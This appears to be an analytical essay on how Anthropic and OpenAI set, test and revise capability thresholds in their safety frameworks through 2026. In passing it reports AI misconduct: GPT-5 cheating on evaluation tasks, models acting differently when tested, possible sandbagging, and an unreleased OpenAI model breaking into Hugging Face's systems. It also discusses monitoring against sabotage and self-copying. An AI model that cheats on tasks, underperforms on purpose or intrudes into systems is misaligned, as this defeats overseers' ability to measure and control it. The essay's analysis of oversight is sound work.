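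Companies also test models one at a time. Kasirzadeh points out that an attacker could combine several models, each below the threshold, to do something none of them could do alone.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

Getting a model to show its full ability takes work, which researchers call elicitation. Testers have to give the model suitable tools, let it retry, and fix trivial faults such as answers in the wrong format. If a company puts in less effort than a determined attacker would, the model's scores will be too low.

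Stein-Perlman collected examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025):

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Where the higher score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR's earlier run of the tasks |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers' better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The company's later recalculation, which counted several attempts |

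He described these examples as cherry-picked, so they do not show how large the error usually is. Anthropic also cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even so, errors of this size could easily change whether a model appears to be above or below a threshold. On the AI research tasks, Anthropic had measured an improvement of only 0.03 from Sonnet 3.6 to its successor, while its score for Sonnet 3.6 differed from METR's by ten times as much.

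A model's chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets. If it succeeds on 10% of tries and the tries are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. A company could accurately report either figure. The 65% figure is more relevant when failed attempts have little consequence for the user and success is easy to recognise, as is often true in hacking, while the 10% figure may be fairer in biology, where one bad answer can waste months of laboratory work.

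The format of a test can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59%. OpenAI asked the models to pick the single correct answer from a list. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer, which is much harder, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

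Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a low score less reassuring.

Meta's case shows that these errors don't prove a model has passed a threshold. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, even after its score rose to 100%. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests did not justify it.

### Do the published results support the companies' conclusions?

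A company has less room to interpret its test results if it decides in advance which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, asks companies to publish these scores and say whether they chose them before or after running the test.

Reed and colleagues applied that standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed then available, but none specified concretely what results would have overturned the company's conclusion, included an example question or gave a full account of the elicitation. Anthropic had published preset scores for individual tests, but readers could not tell how many of them a model had to exceed before the company would change its mind.

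Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison slightly favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind said it placed the model below its biology threshold because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of an attack. A model that beats experts in an exam could well have that limitation, but the published scores did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had it.

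Stein-Perlman reviewed the same companies' conclusions and found similar gaps. OpenAI placed o3 just below its High threshold in biology, although the model matched or beat experts on three of four tests and did well on the fourth. The company did not explain why those results fell short. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. Its deep research tool had solved 70% of them, and the company did not say what percentage would have been sufficient.

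Anthropic's report was hard to follow on cybersecurity too. It ruled out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4, but also reported "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into.

These reviews show that the public could not check the companies' decisions, not that the decisions were wrong. The companies may have had better evidence than they published. Both reviews also date from 2025, before the models that reached the higher thresholds. But the claim that a threshold was low enough because models came close without reaching it relies on judgements that the companies never fully explained.

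### Tests that models outgrow

Tests can also fail in the opposite direction, when models get nearly everything right and the company still does not know whether they could help someone cause harm. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided that one set of biology questions had become so easy that they could no longer rule out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not mention this in its next report, on the Claude 4 models, and just placed those models below the preset score.

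When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed. In biology, the models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly. Because of those results, the company could not argue that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that it was high. The admission was convenient for Anthropic because it gave the company a reason to change its commitments, but the evidence from Opus 4 and its successors supports it.

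METR reported the same difficulty with AI research in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are easy to check, and that figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, they will manage tasks of more than 100 hours by the summer of 2027.

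Somebody has to build tests of that length and pay people to attempt them for comparison. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars. An AI company can afford this, but it would have to keep replacing the tests as they became too easy for newer models.

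Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A threshold for automated AI research depends on this sort of judgement as well as on coding, so a company that ran only automatic tests could conclude too early that a model had reached it. The company could also fail to notice when the models' judgement caught up.

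Both kinds of failure leave a company knowing little more than it did before the test. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability. Test A elicits abilities poorly, so it detects only 8 of those 20. It also wrongly flags 4 of the 80 harmless models. Test B is so easy that it flags nearly every model.

| | Test A: weak elicitation | Test B: too easy |
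|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 40% | 98% |
| Harmless models flagged | 5% | 90% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 14% | 5% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 67% | 21% |

Before any test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 20%. If Test A doesn't flag the model, that chance falls only to 14%, because 12 of the 88 models it doesn't flag are dangerous. If Test B flags the model, the chance rises only to 21%. To interpret either result, a company needs to know how often its test misses a dangerous model and how often it flags a harmless one.

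### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues demanded something close to this in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which gives their own views rather than those of the whole institute. They argue that a test shows the least a model can do, because better elicitation might bring out more. They say companies treat the result as the most it can do, and so are too confident that the model is below a threshold.

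To make the point, they added words to the companies' own sentences, such as inserting "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. They also noticed that OpenAI's 2023 framework let staff investigate and overrule an alarming result but gave them no way to find a dangerous model that had scored low.

Collman and colleagues also question rule-out tests, because they doubt that any one skill is always required for a dangerous task. A model might help to develop a pathogen because it has the practical knowledge of an experienced biologist, because it can learn whatever skill it needs, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A test of practical knowledge would detect only the first of these.

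Critics who say AI companies have unreasonable confidence in their tests quote a requirement that is the strongest evidence against their view. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 called for a report that "makes an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". Two months later, Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4, so it applied stronger safeguards instead of accepting the scores that fell below its limits.

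I think this refutes the charge for one company's handling of one kind of danger, but doesn't refute most of the argument. Anthropic's staff wrote the case and its leaders judged it, and the policy did not say how likely a missed danger had to be for the case to fail. Stein-Perlman could not find an explanation of how Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The report often noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which is little evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds don't refute the argument either, because they allow for progress between tests but help only if the tests detect that progress.

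Collman and colleagues' point about missed dangers doesn't depend on their belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, which many readers will not share. A harder objection is that nobody knows how often the tests miss a dangerous model. Companies cannot easily measure this, because they have no set of models known to enable catastrophes to try their tests on. Companies could still learn something by paying outsiders to repeat the tests with more effort and publishing how much the scores rose.

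### Who decides, and who checks

The company that wants to sell a model also decides whether it is below a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how harm might occur and reviews the test results. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation of those accounts, because it consulted experts while writing them but did not commit to an independent check of the finished versions. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy left it to "the appropriate corporate governance body" to judge whether safeguards were adequate, without naming that body.

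These arrangements give a company more reason to avoid false alarms than missed dangers. A false alarm causes delays and annoys the company's customers, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. Kasirzadeh wanted a way to hold developers responsible when they assign a model too low a risk level, which the first frameworks lacked.

Outside testers can correct part of this. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes using an AI system to read the model's reasoning, which suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose but had cheated on many tasks. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.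 But it depends on the companies for access and honest answers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further into a company than most outside reviews. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's research progress, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also requires a doubling, so METR was working on almost the same question as the company. Researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, but readers cannot check whether it drew the right conclusion from the evidence.

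*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

In the United States, government testers cannot overrule a company. A presidential order of June 2026 invited developers to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but participation is voluntary and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August, the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government had not published it, so outsiders cannot compare its standards with the companies' thresholds.

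The newest check is an accord that President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026. It promised independent audits and protection against models getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the accord.

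The announcement does not give the auditors the job of judging threshold decisions. Their task is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could include reviewing a finding that a model is below High, but does not require it. The controls described in the statement are meant to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways", which concerns how a model behaves more than what it could help a person do. The board committees will review compliance with the accord, which is separate from each company's safety framework.

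Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are also voluntary and that the auditors have no set deadline. A company could still ask its auditor to review threshold decisions. The auditor would then need the full test results, the scores the company had set beforehand, and permission to publish a disagreement.

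## Do companies change the thresholds as models approach them?

Companies have sometimes changed their thresholds as models approached them. The clearest example of a threshold moving away from a model is from February 2026, when Anthropic removed its lower threshold for automated AI research, two weeks after writing that it was getting harder to show that its best model was below that threshold. More often, companies kept a threshold but weakened what it required of them. By contrast, OpenAI lowered both of its cybersecurity thresholds before any model had reached them.

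A company that raises a threshold whenever a model comes near it will never have to act on it, however low the threshold was at first. But a company may also revise a threshold because the first version was badly written. Knowing how close the models were at the time, and whether the company was responding to something it had recently learned, helps to tell these cases apart.

### Anthropic's revisions before Claude Opus 4

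Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its strongest model, Anthropic revised the policy so that this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and now believed that the ability, at the level first described, did not require ASL-3. The revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

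Anthropic also loosened its rules on testing. The 2023 policy required tests every three months and a fixed sixfold margin, measured in effective computing power, between a tested model and the threshold. The new version allowed six months between tests and replaced the margin with informal estimates of how far models might improve. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had finished its latest tests three days past the three-month deadline and, in one area, had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin.

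Anthropic said that the short interval had made its staff rush and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are believable after a year of running the tests. But Anthropic had broken the rule before relaxing it, so it should expect suspicion, even though it reported the breach itself. In return for the looser rule, it accepted a heavier burden of proof, which later led it to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

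That October, Anthropic also made its safeguards less specific. It replaced its list of ASL-3 measures with a description of the results they should achieve, allowed different safeguards for trusted users, and dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers).

In March 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was its leading model, Anthropic added a threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes. It also split its AI research threshold in two.

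The same version dropped Anthropic's commitment to define levels in advance. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and the policy later required it to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic now argued that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

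People dispute whether this broke the original promise. In Anthropic's favour, the March version did contain thresholds that called for more than ASL-3, and two months later the company tested Opus 4 against the one for weapons. Against it, Anthropic cancelled the promise shortly before it was due instead of keeping it. Anthropic's public list of updates also describes the new commitment to review the thresholds but leaves out the commitment it replaced, which readers have to find in the changelog at the back of the policy.

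The change on May 14, 2025 came eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only one kind of insider, the highly sophisticated employee working under a foreign state's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a reason for each threshold that required the standard:

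- For weapons, the danger was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.
- For automated research, the danger was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal it.

The second reason is sound. The first is weaker, because a single insider who stole the model and posted it online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. Neither reason seems to depend on anything Anthropic had discovered that spring. Anthropic may have found that part of the standard hard to meet as the release approached, or it may have reread the standard closely for the first time because it was about to apply it. In either case, the threshold stayed where it was and Opus 4 triggered it, but Anthropic had reduced the requirements that applied once it was triggered.

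### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research more often than any other:

| Date | What a model had to do | Strongest model | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rapid advances could outrun its tests |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: fully automate entry-level research. Higher threshold: dramatically accelerate progress | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | To show which safeguards each ability required |
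| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of a complete rewrite, after the old thresholds proved ambiguous |
| April 2026 | Double the pace at which capabilities advance, not researchers' productivity | Opus 4.6 or a successor | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or help double the pace compared with its fastest earlier stretch | A successor to Opus 4.6 | To capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

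The February change is the strongest evidence that thresholds move. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On February 24, it published a policy without that threshold. The gap between doing one junior employee's job and doubling the speed of AI progress is very large, as Anthropic seems to recognize. It acknowledges in the new policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder requirements. The July version repeats that sentence but still contains no such threshold.

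When Anthropic removed the lower threshold, it could no longer rule out that a model had reached it, but the company kept much of the work that the threshold would have required. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. In February, Anthropic also added a new threshold for models that have access to sensitive systems and could plausibly carry out damaging sabotage, which a model could reach well before it could replace a researcher.

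Anthropic's July revision covers a case where AI greatly speeds up the company's research but something else slows it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not count as reaching the threshold.

In its own example of a doubled pace, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace it would grow 81-fold, because two normal years give 9 × 9. Now suppose, as an invented case, that a chip shortage would have cut growth to threefold, but research done by AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, since two years of threefold growth also give ninefold. But growth is no faster than in a normal year, so the model stays below the threshold.

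Anthropic's reason is that progress in such a case would probably continue at the same rate, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of acceleration. That aim is coherent, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of a company's progress without triggering the threshold. METR estimated in October that AI might be doubling the pace of research at Anthropic. That estimate alone was not enough to determine whether a model had reached the threshold, because the July wording also requires a comparison with the company's fastest earlier progress.

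This threshold matters more than it used to because several of Anthropic's promises now apply only to models that cross it, which the company calls "highly capable". One promise is to get a full outside review of any risk report from which the company has removed important information. By raising the threshold, Anthropic also delayed when it would have to get that review, although it can commission one earlier and has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand one.

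Anthropic changed its higher biology threshold twice in 2026, and the changes did not clearly make it easier or harder to reach. In February, it replaced help to state programmes with help to "threat actors" such as expert-backed teams, but required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. That version also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the earlier thresholds had covered. In May, Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19's but made the ability more demanding. The model must now be able to take the place of a specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world.

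Anthropic barely changed the threshold that its models had already triggered. The July policy still describes it as significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and the company still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. If Anthropic were determined to keep its models below every threshold, it would have rewritten this one first.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

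Anthropic's February 2026 policy, version 3.0, dropped the main promise of the earlier versions, which the company had summarised in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". For each threshold, one column now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a second lists those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

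For the weapons threshold that its models have already triggered, Anthropic's own plan nearly matches what it recommends for every leading developer. The two differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer have security strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers, including states, but its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all its important AI development, and publish the results. It calls the targets in its new safety roadmap "public goals" and not "hard commitments".

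Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make that argument about their own models, it will delay until it can too. It does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, or when it cannot tell how careful its competitors are, which are the situations a company in a race is most likely to face. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause at any time, but this does not commit it to pausing.

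Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. Dropping it was also more honest if Anthropic's leaders no longer believed they would pause alone, because leaving it in place would have misled everyone who relied on it.

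The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's own contribution looks small given competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the trust must both approve. The older versions did not require such an account of overall risk for a model below every threshold.

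The case against version 3.0 is that a unilateral promise is meant to bind a company even when others do not follow. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it told the public that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, so competition was not a new reason to withdraw the promise in 2026. Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The Federation of American Scientists had called such commitments "costly signals" of seriousness, but they are much weaker evidence for policymakers deciding whether to regulate if a company withdraws them as the sacrifice approaches.

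The new policy also brings back the problem of a moving baseline. Anthropic's thresholds still use fixed comparisons, but its decision to release a model can now depend partly on what other companies have released.

Which side is right depends mainly on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure. If so, version 3.0 gave up a valuable commitment. Otherwise, it replaced a false assurance with a more accurate one, and the mistake was making the promise in 2023. Either way, a model can now reach Anthropic's highest threshold without obliging the company to stop. The rewrite bears out Karnofsky's doubt that voluntary promises could stop a commercial race.

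### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI made most of its changes on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3, then its newest reasoning model. The company already believed that its models were close to being able to help novices with biological weapons.

OpenAI has moved its thresholds in both directions. It made High and Critical harder to reach in biology, and apparently High in self-improvement too, but made both levels easier to reach in cybersecurity. OpenAI still applied High to ChatGPT agent three months after the biology change, so that change is not good evidence that the company raises thresholds as models approach them.

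OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing a model. The old rule required a grade of Medium or lower after safeguards, while the new one requires a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Both rules depend on OpenAI's judgement, so it is hard to say which is stricter. The old one at least required the company to state publicly that a model with its safeguards in place was no more than a Medium risk. When OpenAI cleared Astra for release in September 2026, it had to find only that the safeguards were sufficient.

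Removing the Low and Medium levels changed no safeguards, because neither level had required any. But the levels had given outsiders some warning, as when o1-preview was rated Medium in biology. The new framework has no level that could warn them before a model approaches High.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. It is hard to see how such a model would not threaten severe harm.

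Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but doubted that any social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with warning. He thought the purpose of such a framework was to track dangers long before they become problems. He also asked o3 to assess the argument, and its answer was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

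There is little sign that OpenAI removed the persuasion category so that it could release a particular model. It had rated models such as o1 Medium for persuasion, which already allowed their release. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in a separate framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, which covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI removed two other dangers from its tracked categories in 2025. It narrowed its weapons category to biology and chemistry, dropping radiological and nuclear weapons, and it moved models that copy themselves to a list of research subjects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, that list is for risks that companies do not yet understand well or cannot yet test. This reasonably describes self-copying models in 2025, but the move also removed the requirement to act if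 one appeared.

The last important change was a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar provision ten months later, in version 3.0 of its policy. Both policies make one company's precautions depend on those of its least careful serious competitor. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a competitor has released such a model, and OpenAI must announce that it is relaxing its safeguards.

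### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced another revision on August 18, 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also dates most of the framework's text to 2023, although OpenAI had changed many of the definitions in 2025.

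OpenAI's announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not propose to move any threshold, although the timing invites suspicion because the company was rewriting its rules just as a model reached the highest level. The announcement describes a gap in the safeguards. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training run or internal use in which a model could operate tools. The company wants the new framework to connect the safeguards for training and release, and to account for the settings in which future models will work.

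OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before it continues a major training run, and described the framework for them as still in progress. OpenAI's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards during research, internal use and release, but is not a new set of thresholds.

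In the meantime, OpenAI applied the existing rules. On September 1 it found that Astra had reached Critical, the highest threshold, using the two conditions from April 2025. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This is good evidence against the claim that companies always move their thresholds as models approach them, though the new version of the rules could still change the threshold for Astra's successors.

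### Were these corrections or retreats?

The table sorts 33 changes to the two companies' thresholds, tests and required safeguards. It leaves out changes to reporting and oversight, most of which added duties.

| Kind of change | Anthropic | OpenAI, April 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised | Self-copying (2024); entry-level research (February 2026); pace of AI progress (July 2026) | High biology; Critical biology; High self-improvement | 6 |
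| Duties weakened | Test interval, safety margin, ASL-2 security, list of ASL-3 measures, trusted users (2024); next-level tests (March 2025); insiders (May 2025); promise to withhold models (February 2026) | Relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release | 9 |
| Category dropped | Radiological and nuclear weapons (February 2026) | Persuasion; radiological and nuclear weapons; self-copying | 4 |
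| Clarified | Scope of ASL-3 security (2024); research threshold split (March 2025); meaning of a doubled pace (April 2026) | Fixed baseline for biology; Low and Medium levels removed | 5 |
| Tightened | Research threshold added, burden of proof (2024); state weapons programmes (March 2025); sabotage (February 2026) | High cybersecurity; Critical cybersecurity | 6 |
| Mixed | Higher biology threshold (February and May 2026) | Rule for release | 3 |

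Someone else could divide or classify these changes differently, and some matter much more than others. Dropping the promise to withhold models matters more than the other eight weakened duties together. Still, 19 of the 33 changes loosened the policies and six tightened them, which is too large a difference to be explained by how the changes were divided or classified.

The companies reply that first drafts need correcting, as they said from the beginning. OpenAI called its 2023 levels speculative, and Anthropic has always described its policy as a living document. Some of the early text was plainly unworkable, such as OpenAI's requirement that a Critical model find flaws "across all software projects", and OpenAI could not have fixed it if the policy had been unrevisable.

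If revisions only corrected honest errors, we might expect them to loosen and tighten the policies about equally often. Changes to the thresholds were roughly balanced, as the companies raised six, lowered two and added three. But the companies also weakened nine duties, and the only clear strengthening was Anthropic's heavier burden of proof. Even this could be innocent, since people who write ambitious plans usually promise too much and then cut back. But the effect on anyone who relied on the original promise is the same as if the company had planned to retreat.

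The timing of the changes is more informative than the totals. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, and removed the entry-level research threshold when it could barely rule out that a model had reached it. In both cases, the company had a specific model to assess and a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI, by contrast, lowered both of its cybersecurity thresholds long before a model triggered them. There is therefore real evidence that Anthropic moved its AI research thresholds out of reach, but little evidence that either company did so for biology or that OpenAI did so for cybersecurity.

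### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not restrict what the change may be, so a company can raise a threshold or drop a safeguard.

Anthropic's rule is stricter about timing. The company commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect and to recording the differences in a changelog. Without that changelog, outsiders could not reconstruct most of the company's revisions. Anthropic's board must approve the changes after consulting the trust.

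The law may also affect these policies less than it seems to, because both companies handle their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic addresses the law's definition of catastrophic risk in what it calls separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to its obligations in California and Europe, but the two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, and the company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If the law's requirements apply only to the Governance Framework, OpenAI could rewrite a threshold in the Preparedness Framework and have to justify the change publicly only if it carried over.

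## What happened when models reached the higher thresholds in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI rated models High in cybersecurity, then Critical in cybersecurity, and finally High in AI self-improvement. It released all of them. The Critical rating led OpenAI to pause part of its work on the model, Astra, and delay the release while it strengthened the safeguards, but Astra was on sale within a month of the first warning.

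### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As in biology the year before, it did so as a precaution, because it had no proof that the model could automate whole attacks but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, soon complained that OpenAI had skipped protections that its framework requires before a model is used widely in-house. These protections guard against the model acting against its operators. The group argued that skipping them also broke the California law that holds developers to their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that can also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

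OpenAI may well have meant that from the start. But a company that explains a requirement only after a model has triggered it can choose a convenient interpretation, and under this one OpenAI had nothing more to do.

That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which showed that the danger behind the complaint was real. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had also switched off its production safeguards for the test and later concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. The incident shows that OpenAI could misjudge which of its models needed safeguards, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the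 ones it lacked.

### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

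On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but most research, product work and deployment continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Constantin reported that OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, nevertheless said it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

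OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, declared the safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, it released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

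The release came 27 days after the first notice, so the threshold could have delayed it by at most 27 days. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI had not announced a release date and might have needed some of that time anyway.

### Which delays did the threshold cause?

OpenAI was responding to two events at once, so the threshold may not explain everything that followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the framework, which committed the company to pausing development of a Critical model. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

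On September 1, OpenAI gave a different account, writing that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. The dates support this version. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it began no later than August 4, three days before the company announced its finding about Astra.

| What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
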